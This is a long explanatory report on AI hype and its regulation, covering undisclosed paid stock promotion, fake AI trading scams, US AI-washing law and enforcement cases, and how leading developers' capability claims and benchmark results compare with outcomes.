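Other writers have deliberately hidden that they were paid. In 2017 the SEC charged 27 firms and people over paid articles that praised stocks on sites including Yahoo Finance and Benzinga without disclosing the payment. According to the SEC, the writers falsely stated in more than 250 of the articles that the companies hadn't paid them. The SEC didn't charge the websites.

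Start-ups have more recently bought space in mainstream newsletters. Arnold's *Shark Tank*, an investigation for Hunterbrook Media, examined seven companies that raised money from the public with help from the marketing firm DealMaker. The daily business newsletter Morning Brew ran advertisements for such offerings in 165 editions in 2025. Most of the advertisements Arnold reviewed had some label marking them as paid, but none disclosed the amount. At least one securities lawyer told Arnold that the law requires that disclosure.

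Several of Arnold's examples involve AI. RAD Intel, which calls itself "the ChatGPT of marketing", claimed Adobe's backing based on an $8,000 grant. It toned down the claim after Arnold asked about it. Miso Robotics told investors that the first production run of its "AI-powered" frying robot had "sold out in a week". Arnold found that the company was leasing the robots rather than selling them, and had at most three in use when the claim first appeared. Miso's chief executive replied that "sold out" was fair because customers had committed to leasing every available unit.

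Even if Arnold is right, the robot may fry chips well, because Miso's claim was about demand. An investor could have disproved that claim without learning anything about the machine. Lying about whether a product uses AI at all is called AI washing, and it has its own body of law. Arnold's publisher has an investment arm that can trade on its reporting, though it said it held no positions related to this article. This financial interest matters little because readers can check most of the findings against the companies' own filings.

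### Why newsletters escape most regulation

People who sell investment advice in the United States generally have to register as advisers and act in their clients' interests. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 exempts publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a "general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court decided that this exemption covers investment newsletters.

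Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after criminal convictions that included taking a client's money, but he kept publishing newsletters. The Court ruled that the SEC couldn't stop him because he gave all subscribers the same general advice, not advice tailored to their circumstances, and didn't time the newsletters to particular market events. The Court also noted that nobody had suggested the newsletters contained false information or promoted stocks in which Lowe had an interest. The ruling makes it easy for unpopular or mistaken analysts to publish, which is probably right, but it leaves buyers of AI stock tips without the protection that an adviser's clients get.

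The ruling helps to explain the fine print on the AI pitches. InvestorPlace and Chaikin Analytics both promise in their advertisements to help ordinary people get rich, but their disclosures deny that they give personalised advice, which keeps them closer to Lowe's position. The SEC tells investors to read such a disclaimer as a refusal of an adviser's responsibilities. Both Truth in Advertising reports also note that, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, fine print can't make up for an otherwise misleading advertisement.

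Publishers remain liable for fraud even if they don't have to register. In the 2003 case over a false stock tip, a judge found Agora and its subsidiaries liable in 2007, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009. In 2019 the FTC sued Agora Financial and several affiliates over two publications. The companies promised that one would cure type 2 diabetes in 28 days without changing diet or exercise. They promised that the other, *Congress' Secret $1.17 Trillion Giveaway*, would show readers how to claim "Congressional Checks", but it contained only a strategy for investing in dividend-paying shares. The companies settled in 2021 for more than $2 million and accepted an order that bars them from making such claims.

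The second book has nothing to do with AI, but it resembles Project Omega in that customers pay to learn about an exciting secret and receive stock tips. The secret can be a government programme one year and an AI breakthrough the next, so the use of AI as a theme is evidence of what sells at the moment, not of how far the technology has advanced.

The FTC used the settlement to send 34,893 refunds worth $2,052,868, or about $59 each. The watchdog Truth in Advertising put the Agora group's 2021 revenue at roughly $500 million, so the settlement cost about a day and a half of sales, and penalties this light do little to make a newsletter's claims more believable. In June 2021, four months after the order, the watchdog complained to the FTC that Agora companies were already violating the order, according to the timeline in its *Agora (Monument & Cathedral Holdings)*.

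### Fake AI traders on WhatsApp

Some promoters sell supposed AI trading services rather than stocks or newsletters. On 29 September 2026 the SEC sued two supposed trading platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, which allegedly took more than $15 million from hundreds of people. Both promised to trade with AI, and TSAI Pro's customers rented AI "bots" that were supposed to trade for them. The SEC alleges that neither platform did any trading, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026).

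Cryptoaiml allegedly found its victims through WhatsApp groups. The leader of one group, "Citadel AI Community", posed as the real president of the trading firm Citadel Securities, using biographical details copied from the firm's website. Other members pretended to be ordinary investors and posted about large gains. The organisers claimed a "98% accuracy rate" for their AI trading signals and promised that Citadel would bear up to 90% of the risk. More than 300 people lost about $12.5 million, an average of around $40,000 each. They could watch invented profits grow on a screen, but when they tried to withdraw money, the organisers said their accounts were frozen and demanded further payments to unlock them. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports these details and notes that no court has tested the allegations.

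The 98% figure is a claim about capability, unlike almost everything in the newsletter pitches, and simple arithmetic makes it look absurd. Suppose a system trades all its money once a day, gaining 1% when it is right and losing 1% when it is wrong. At 98% accuracy, it would multiply its money about elevenfold in a year of 250 trading days. Its owner would have little reason to share it with strangers on WhatsApp.

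Similar cases have become common. In December 2025 the SEC accused a group of platforms and investment clubs, including one called AI Wealth, of taking more than $14 million from the public in much the same way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Crypto Firms in $14m Investment Scam*. One of those clubs never contested a separate lawsuit about false statements in an official filing, and a court entered a default judgment against it in April 2026, according to the SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) reports that a month later the SEC sued a Texas trader over a $12.3 million scheme that offered supposed AI bots and guaranteed profits of over 100% in as little as 21 days.

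Hundreds of people handed over their savings, but their losses don't show how much the AI label contributed. Some of them probably thought that AI could predict markets. But they also thought that they were dealing with a famous trading firm, that the SEC had approved the platform, and that other members of the group were getting rich. The SEC called the schemes high-tech versions of old-fashioned scams, and the same organisers might have done nearly as well if they had claimed to have a secret formula instead of AI.

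### Does promotion move prices?

Researchers have measured how stock promotion affects trading much more carefully than how it affects what people believe. Most of this work covers small, thinly traded companies, and none of the studies below is specifically about AI.

Spam emails provide some of the clearest evidence. In *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain (2007) matched a large sample of stock spam with trading in the companies it promoted. A stock had a 70% chance of being the most heavily traded in the sample on a day when it was promoted by spam, compared with 4% on a day when it wasn't. Someone who bought on the day of the heaviest spam and sold two days after the spam ended would have lost about 5.5% on average, before fees. For the more heavily promoted half of the stocks, a spammer who bought the day before the spam began and sold on the day it was heaviest would have gained about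 4%.

German brokerage records give a better idea of who buys. In *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?*, Leuz, Meyer and colleagues (2017) compared 421 schemes in which promoters talked up a stock and then sold it with the trades of more than 110,000 customers of a large bank. Nearly 6% of active investors had bought into at least one scheme, and they lost nearly 30% on average. Past trading behavior predicted who would take part better than age or other personal details did. Some participants were habitual short-term traders who may have known what they were buying and hoped to sell before the price fell.

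The undisclosed paid articles from the 2017 SEC cases had a weaker effect. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* (Clarke, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared paid articles on the investment site Seeking Alpha with genuine ones. The paid articles attracted more attention, and commenters showed no sign of being able to tell them apart from genuine ones. Yet trading volume and prices reacted less to the paid articles. The market as a whole seems to have discounted them, even though many individual readers didn't.

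Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) found in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* that after the SEC announced its cases, retail investors traded less on all articles on these sites, even honest ones. For small companies, trading volume fell by nearly a quarter. The prosecutor in the Nate case warned of a similar effect on real AI breakthroughs.

These studies show that paid promotion can get people to trade and sometimes raises prices for a while, but they are only indirect evidence that AI promotion changes beliefs about AI. Promoters may cause part of a price rise by buying first, and Frieder and Zittrain found that prices rose before the heaviest spam. A buyer may also think the claims are nonsense but expect to sell to someone who believes them. A few dozen buyers can move the price of a thinly traded stock a lot while everyone else's opinion stays the same.

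Enthusiasm for AI can also lead to more promotion of it. In an analyst's note on MarketWise, Zacks SCR (2026) observes that demand for the company's newsletters has been strong when markets were volatile or rising very fast, because investors feared a fall or missing out. If people subscribe to AI newsletters because AI stocks have already soared, the newsletters may be profiting from excitement they did little to create.

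Trading data can also miss changes in belief. Someone could watch the whole Project Omega video, decide not to subscribe, and still tell friends that Elon Musk is about to release a revolutionary AI. A better test would be to ask people what they think AI can do, show some of them the video, and then ask everyone again.

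## AI washing: what the law forbids and what enforcement has found

Companies that lie about their AI break the same laws as companies that lie about anything else. The United States has no separate offence of AI washing, a term adapted from "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. In 2021 the truck maker Nikola agreed to pay $125 million over charges that its founder had misled investors. One promotional video showed a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a survey of the AI cases, explains that presenting an app as AI when it relies on a call centre is legally much the same.

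Different laws protect investors and customers. Securities law covers anyone who buys shares, including in a start-up's private funding round, and the SEC, federal prosecutors and investors can all bring cases under it. The FTC protects customers from deceptive advertising and can act even when no one has sold shares.

### When a false claim becomes illegal

A securities case first requires a statement that was false or that misled people by omission. Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. Workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, entered most of the orders handled by Presto's own technology. A few restaurants reached 95% by Presto's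 definition, but most investors would have understood the figure to mean that a machine was doing the work.

The statement also has to be material, which means that a reasonable investor would probably have taken it into account. An investor should care a lot whether software or a person abroad takes a restaurant's orders, even if the restaurant cares only that the orders are right. Software can serve ten times as many restaurants at little extra cost, and a call centre can't. The SEC cited an analyst covering Presto's shares who learned how much of the work people were doing only when the company disclosed it in November 2023, and who would have considered this material in rating the stock.

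The level of fault required depends on who brings the case. Investors who sue under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, must show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless, and that the deception cost them money. Criminal prosecutors must prove deliberate fraud beyond a reasonable doubt. But when a company is selling securities, the SEC can win some cases by proving only negligence, and it used that standard against Presto. So a founder who sincerely believes a false number can still break the law by failing to check it.

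Courts let sellers make vague boasts, which the law calls puffery. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, on its own, puffery, because nobody can measure the claim and reasonable customers don't rely on it. For the same reason, a company can usually call its AI "revolutionary" or "world-class". The rule assumes that people discount vague praise, but small traders took analysts' "buy" recommendations at face value, which suggests that many people don't. Still, a court that punished such claims would have to decide which products are world-class, and it is hard to see how it could.

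Opinions get more protection than facts, but less than many speakers seem to think. The leading case is *Omnicare* (2015), in which investors sued a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still win by showing that the speaker didn't hold the opinion, that the opinion contained a false fact, or that the speaker left out something important about its basis. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who sincerely believes that the company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market and says this is because of a patented technology. If the technology doesn't exist, that part of the statement is false.

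Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't win a private suit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Several appeals courts treat these as separate defences, so good enough warnings can protect even a forecast that the speaker didn't believe. General warnings aren't enough, and neither is a warning that something might happen when it already has.

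This safe harbour doesn't protect companies from the SEC or prosecutors. It also doesn't cover private start-ups or statements made in connection with an initial public offering, such as Anthropic's. However, judges have developed a similar doctrine that protects forecasts with specific warnings.

The FTC often has an easier task, because advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If they don't, the FTC doesn't have to prove that the advertisement is false or that anyone meant to deceive. A company that advertises 98% accuracy without having tested its product has broken the rules even if later tests confirm the figure. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company must have tests that prove it.

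### Four sentences, from precise to vague

Suppose a company that sells an order-taking system makes four claims about it:

- "Our AI completes 90% of orders unaided."
- "We expect our AI to complete 99% of orders by the end of 2028."
- "Our revolutionary AI will change how the world eats."
- "We are close to general AI."

Anyone with access to the company's records can check the 90% claim by counting orders. If the true figure is 20%, the claim is false, and it is almost certainly material if the system is the company's main product. A founder who knew the true figure could go to prison, and one who never checked could still face an SEC action. If the company advertised the figure to restaurants without testing it, the FTC could act without knowing the true figure. Presto's choice of terms suggests that the company's best defence would be to dispute the meaning of "unaided".

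The 2028 forecast can't be false yet, and even if the company misses the target, investors will have to show that something was wrong with the forecast when the company made it. An email in which the chief engineer called 99% impossible would be excellent evidence. Without evidence like that, a listed company that had warned about accents, background noise and unusual menus would probably win a private suit. But the forecast also implies that the company has some reason to expect 99%, so the company could be liable if an executive made the number up, particularly if the SEC brought the case.

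An advertisement's claim that an AI is revolutionary or has changed how the world eats is puffery and almost certainly legally safe, because nobody can test it. But if the same advertisement said that the system had already replaced the order-takers at 500 restaurants, readers would take "revolutionary" as a summary of that claim, which a regulator could check.

"We are close to general AI" may be the most valuable of the four to a company raising money, and it is very hard to punish. It is partly an opinion and partly a forecast, it gives no date, and experts disagree about what general AI is. An investor would need to show that the speaker didn't believe it or was hiding facts that contradicted it. A company would take a real risk by making this claim if it had defined general AI in a contract, measured its models against that definition and found them far short. Leaving the term undefined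 would be safer, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer that.

Most claims about the future go unpunished because fraud requires a statement to be false when it is made, and an honest forecast can fail. The rule makes sense because companies would stop publishing forecasts if they were liable for every one that failed, and the public would know less about what developers expect. But it also makes exaggeration least risky where listeners are least able to check it. The absence of fraud cases over predictions of general AI is therefore very weak evidence about whether those predictions are sound or dishonest.

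### What the companies misrepresented

The simplest cases involve companies that said they used AI in ways they didn't. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, claimed that its AI learned from clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia didn't have the AI and machine learning capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and claimed to offer "expert AI-driven forecasts". Neither case involved an advance in AI. Investment firms had used machine learning for years, so a client misled by Delphia's claim would still have had a roughly accurate idea of what the technology could do.

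Presto and Nate passed off human work as automation, which is a more serious misrepresentation of what AI can do. From November 2021 to September 2022, all of Presto's units in restaurants ran on technology supplied by another company, Hi Auto, but Presto described it as "our technology". Presto also reported that the system completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at its largest customer. The SEC objected that Presto hadn't verified those figures or said whose technology achieved them, though it didn't find them false.

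In September 2022 Presto began installing its own system, which turned speech into text and showed the text to a worker abroad, who typed in the order. The system couldn't process any order without that worker. Yet Presto told investors in five official filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that its product eliminated "human order taking". Its executives knew this was false. In January 2023 one of them raised concern that the company was quoting a figure above 95% to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its claims between October and December 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating.

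The SEC's civil complaint against Albert Saniger, Nate's founder, adds details to the indictment. It alleges that Saniger claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% and had workers process investors' orders first, so that the app would seem to run smoothly when they tried it. If so, testing the app before investing would have made an investor more confident but no better informed. Prosecutors say that Saniger also restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate confidential as a trade secret. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger kept insisting that people handled only a few tasks even after a June 2022 news article questioned Nate's use of AI. The company collapsed a year later.

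Several prominent "AI fraud" cases are mostly about invented customers or money. The SEC (2024) alleges that Ilit Raz, the founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, lied about its customers, its revenue and the number of job candidates on its platform, and defrauded investors of at least $21 million. An SEC official called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". The Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud* puts the money raised at $27 million.

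The case of AllHere, which made chatbots for schools, is similar. Prosecutors accuse its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, of inflating the company's finances (Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). According to the indictment, AllHere told investors that it had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when its real revenue was about $11,000. The company later built "Ed", an AI chatbot for students in Los Angeles. The school district had paid AllHere $3 million when it ended its dealings with the company, about three months after unveiling Ed (Fortune, 2026). That is a reason to doubt the product, but the charges concern what the founder told investors about the business.

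The same is true of the largest new criminal case in this group. On 17 April 2026 prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a ten-count indictment against the former chief executive and former finance chief of iLearningEngines, which marketed itself as an AI-driven education company. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) warns other companies to expect scrutiny even when the alleged misconduct is conventional accounting fraud. The iLearningEngines case is about disputed accounts, so it isn't evidence that AI doesn't work.

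Other companies had a real product and overstated how well it performed. Kubient, an advertising company, told investors in its public offering that its AI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products. The SEC says Kubient had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to related criminal charges, so this is one of the few cases that doesn't rest on allegations or a settlement.

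Most of the FTC's cases are of this kind. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay also told customers that they could use it to sue people and produce valid legal documents, which made "robot lawyer" a claim about performance rather than puffery. Workado sold a supposedly 98% accurate tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate in tests on general text, where random guessing would be 50% accurate. It had been built to classify academic writing but was sold for other kinds of text too, so the 98% may have originally been an honest result from a narrower test.

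Evolv sold AI security scanners to schools and claimed that they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing, and set off alarms for harmless items. Air AI mostly made claims about how much its customers would earn, which depended on more than how well its AI worked. The FTC says that the company used false earnings promises to persuade small business owners to pay for coaching and for the right to resell its conversational AI, and that some lost as much as $250,000.

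| Company | Who acted | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC | Paid $225,000 without admitting the findings, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions | SEC | Paid $175,000 without admitting the findings, March 2024 |
| Presto | SEC | Settled without admission or penalty, January 2025 |
| Nate | SEC and prosecutors | Founder pleaded not guilty; status conference set for 5 November 2026 |
| Joonko | SEC and prosecutors | Founder charged, June 2024 |
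| AllHere | Prosecutors | Founder in talks to resolve the case, April 2025 |
| iLearningEngines | Prosecutors | Two former executives indicted, April 2026 |
| Kubient | SEC and prosecutors | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison, March 2025 |
| DoNotPay | FTC | Agreed to pay $193,000; order final in early 2025 |
| Workado | FTC | Accepted an order to stop unsupported claims, 2025 |
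| Evolv | FTC | Settled; some schools could cancel their contracts, November 2024 |
| Air AI | FTC | Sued, August 2025 |

The AllHere entry comes from Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*, and the dates for Nate come from Quinn Emanuel.

The companies' payments have been small. Presto paid nothing, partly because the SEC took its poor finances into account, and DoNotPay's $193,000 is less than some start-ups spend on a launch. Individuals can face much harsher penalties. Each of the two charges against Saniger carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, though Kubient's former chief executive was sentenced to just over one year. A pardon can also remove the penalty, as when President Trump pardoned Nikola's founder in March 2025.

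### The SEC, the courts and regulators abroad

The SEC is bringing fewer cases of all kinds. In the year to 30 September 2026, it filed 348 enforcement actions, 235 of them standalone cases, and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, according to the SEC (2026). WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes this as a continued decline, but notes that the agency's leaders don't measure success by counting cases. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls the policy "quality over quantity". The SEC's new AI-related cases include its September suits against the fake trading platforms on WhatsApp, which allegedly did no AI trading at all.

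The SEC has started to look at bigger companies. David Woodcock, who became its enforcement director in May 2026, told Reuters on 30 October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. He said investors need accurate information "so that [they] know what they're getting into", and where companies don't provide it, "then enforcement will be present". *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports that the interview came as investors worried about a bubble and about circular deals, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases. Woodcock therefore seems at least as concerned about financial risk as about what the systems can do.

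EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that the Reuters report named no company, filing or deal under examination. The EconoTimes article also describes two earlier attempts to make AI disclosures clearer, neither of which is a binding rule. In June 2024 SEC staff said they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, which is close to the FTC's standard. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI. A definition would help because a company that has written down what counts as AI can't easily claim later that it meant something weaker.

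Investors are suing more often even as the SEC files fewer cases. They filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Cornerstone Research cited by Quinn Emanuel. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports another 15 in the first half of 2026. That was about 13% of the 117 new federal class actions Cornerstone counted. Another consultancy, NERA, counted 118 and also found a record number involving AI, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

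These numbers overstate how much AI washing investors have alleged. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) found 51 AI-related class actions from 2020 to 2025 and sorted the allegations into AI washing, failure to disclose AI's risks or limitations, and algorithms that went wrong. In the first half of 2026, five of the 15 new cases related to data centres, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Securities Class Action Trends*. A company can mislead investors about a data centre without saying anything false about what AI can do.

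Class actions do reach larger companies. In June 2025, shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI features to Siri. But a complaint shows only that a law firm thought the case was worth bringing. Law firms usually file these cases after the share price has fallen, so an increase in AI class actions could reflect more lying or only larger shareholder losses.

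Outcomes would be more useful than counts, but few cases have produced a ruling on the facts. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed some claims against the lender Upstart and let others about the performance of its AI model go ahead. The judge was deciding whether the allegations were sufficient to proceed, not whether they were true. Courts dismiss about half of all US securities class actions and companies settle nearly all the rest, so investors can win a large settlement without anyone establishing what the AI could do.

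Regulators outside the United States have also addressed AI washing. Canada's securities regulators warned companies about it in a December 2024 notice. In November 2025, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission and its consumer agency announced 20 suspected cases in online shops. Many involved household appliances whose sellers had described an ordinary sensor as AI. The Korean cases probably did little to change anyone's view of advanced AI, though they may have taught some shoppers that a product labeled "AI" can contain only a simple sensor.

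### What the cases can and can't prove

The cases are good evidence that money shapes claims, which is the first premise of the complaint about hype. Presto was raising money while it made its false statements, its executives discussed the problem privately, and it corrected the record only after it learned of the investigation. That sequence is hard to explain as an honest mistake about technology. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, but the SEC quoted the company's internal messages, which are much better evidence than the settlement itself.

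Enforcement cases are poor evidence of how common AI washing is. Nobody knows how many companies make claims about AI, let alone how many of those claims are false, so the number of cases can't be converted into a rate. Regulators also choose cases they expect to win, and a false percentage with an incriminating email is easier to prosecute than a misleading speech about the next decade. The record would therefore be full of small companies with precise false numbers even if large companies with vague claims misled far more people.

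False claims are also easier to discover when a company fails. Nate collapsed, AllHere went bankrupt, Joonko shut down and Nasdaq delisted Presto. Investors who have lost their money complain, and former employees have less reason to keep quiet. A start-up that used hidden workers in 2022, got its software working in 2024 and then prospered might have told the same lie as Nate without ever appearing in a court record. If such companies exist, disguised labour is more common than the cases suggest, but some of the false claims later came true.

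The falling number of SEC actions doesn't show that companies have become more honest, since the agency changed its policy over the same period. Quinn Emanuel notes that the Nate case is the first of its kind to head for trial, and that the limits of liability remain unclear because earlier defendants settled. Even a conviction might not clarify them much, because a claimed success rate above 90% against an actual automation rate of zero is an easy case, and most disputes about AI marketing are over smaller differences.

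None of the companies in the table is a frontier developer. The lack of such cases is some evidence that frontier developers' claims about released products aren't wildly false, because those products have millions of users and the companies have plenty of money for investors to sue over. It isn't strong evidence, because investigations can be slow. The SEC settled with Presto more than a year after the company learned it was under investigation, and the FTC's latest inquiry into frontier developers began only in 2026. The lack of cases is almost no evidence about whether frontier developers' forecasts are accurate.

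### How hidden workers can mislead people about the frontier

Even a small company's false claim about its product can distort beliefs about AI in general. Someone who watched Nate's app buy shoes from an unfamiliar website in 2021, apparently by itself, might reasonably have concluded that AI could use any online shop. A person can do that easily, so the demonstration would have been convincing. The viewer would have overestimated the technology of the day and might have passed that belief on to people who had never heard of Nate.

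Fake automation can also hide real progress. Presto's first system completed no orders without a worker. The improved version, which it began testing in June 2023, needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders and handled roughly 30% alone. That was a big improvement in less than a year, though at only a few restaurants. But anyone who had believed the earlier filings thought the system already handled more than 95% of orders alone, so the accurate figure looked like a steep drop.

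Exposing the trick can make people underestimate AI. "It's really people in the Philippines" is a memorable story, and people may assume the same of the next product that looks too good. But Nate was no evidence either way about whether AI could shop online. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an AI agent that could fill a shopping basket in a web browser, though it handed control back to the user for payment. Anyone who had concluded from Nate that AI couldn't shop online would have been wrong within two years of Nate's collapse.

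It isn't always clear whether people are assisting an AI or replacing it. In 2024 The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 at Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, which used cameras and sensors to charge customers without a checkout. Amazon disputed this, saying the reviewers mostly labelled data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. In both accounts, people watched shoppers on video. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how often it would have got the bill right without human review.

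Hidden workers are a much less plausible explanation for what the leading language models do. A popular chatbot answers huge numbers of people within seconds, in dozens of languages, and no call centre could keep up. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained network, and run it on a computer with no internet connection. A few such tests rule out Nate-style hidden workers for that model, whatever its developer stands to gain.

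Robots and unreleased systems are easier to fake, because the audience usually sees a short demonstration that the company controls. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely assisted the humanoid robots that served drinks and chatted with guests. A guest who assumed the robots were acting alone would have got an accurate impression of their motors and hands but overestimated their AI. To judge such a demonstration, it helps to ask who was controlling the robot, how many attempts the company made, and whether an outsider could choose the next task.

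## Capability claims by the leading AI developers, checked against results

Although customers can test what the leading AI developers sell, the companies can still publish accurate results that give most readers a false impression.

### How a true result can mislead

In April 2025 Meta announced that Maverick, one of its new Llama 4 models, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, but it came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and hadn't released, as the company acknowledged in small print. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

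A developer can get a similar effect by choosing which benchmark to talk about. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering by 164 to 167, so each company could truthfully have claimed to have the best model. Some benchmarks are also unreliable. Epoch recently reviewed eight, verified one, found flaws in three and lacked the information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

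Announcing only the successes can mislead even when every success is real. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, for under $2,000 each. Willison pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that the company didn't mention how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. A commentator at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. For its next batch, in October, OpenAI reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or 9%. At that rate, if failures cost as much as successes, each success costs about eleven times the quoted price.

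In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person draw a duck and shuffle cups, and to chat aloud about what was happening. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported that Google had instead given the model still images and typed prompts. A note under the video said that Google had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, and a separate blog post showed some of the real prompts, but few viewers would have read it. The video was misleading about what Gemini could do at the time, though about a year later Google and OpenAI both offered live video conversations fairly similar to the one it showed.

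In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording of the company's Duplex AI phoning a hair salon and booking an appointment in a convincingly human voice. Google said that year that human operators could take over calls, but not how often they did. A year after the demonstration, it told the New York Times that people in a call centre started about a quarter of Duplex's calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest, which means the AI handled roughly 64% of calls alone.

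Developers also move too quickly from a benchmark score to the claim that AI can do a job. OpenAI advertised "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks" for GPT-6 Astra, and supported this with simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, a big improvement on an earlier model's 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra did none of the office tasks in Epoch's own test well enough to replace an employee.

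### Eight dated claims

Selective quotation can make the developers look prescient or dishonest, so the table below follows a rule. It lists well-known public statements by developers or their executives that are specific enough for an outsider to check and that either set a deadline no later than the end of 2026 or describe the present. The statements cover self-driving, coding and office work, and mathematics and discovery, with at least one correct and one incorrect claim in each area. Because of this selection, the share of correct claims in the table isn't an estimate of how often executives are right.

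| Date and speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016, Elon Musk (Tesla) | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019, Elon Musk | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| December 2024, Waymo | Driverless rides for the public in Miami | End of 2026 | Met, January 2026 |
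| January 2025, Sam Altman (OpenAI) | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Vague, probably missed |
| March 2025, Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| March 2025, Kevin Weil (OpenAI) | AI will overtake people at competitive programming | End of 2025 | Met, September 2025 |
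| June 2025, Sam Altman | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" will probably arrive | End of 2026 | Met, May 2026 |
| October 2025, Kevin Weil | GPT-5 "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" | None | False |

Musk's promises are the worst in the table. Tesla didn't start a paid robotaxi service until June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each. In 2016 the company released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Reuters reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, later testified that the car was following a route Tesla had mapped in advance and that drivers had taken over during test runs. Driverless taxis were feasible, however, and Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, within the deadline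 Musk had set for Tesla.

Amodei's forecast is harder to score. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and possibly essentially all of it in twelve. Most listeners would have taken this to mean code everywhere, and by September 2025 that was clearly wrong. In October 2025 Amodei defended the prediction by saying that it had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers, which is a much narrower claim. By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude had written over 90% of the company's new code, according to a headline in Linford's *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (2026).

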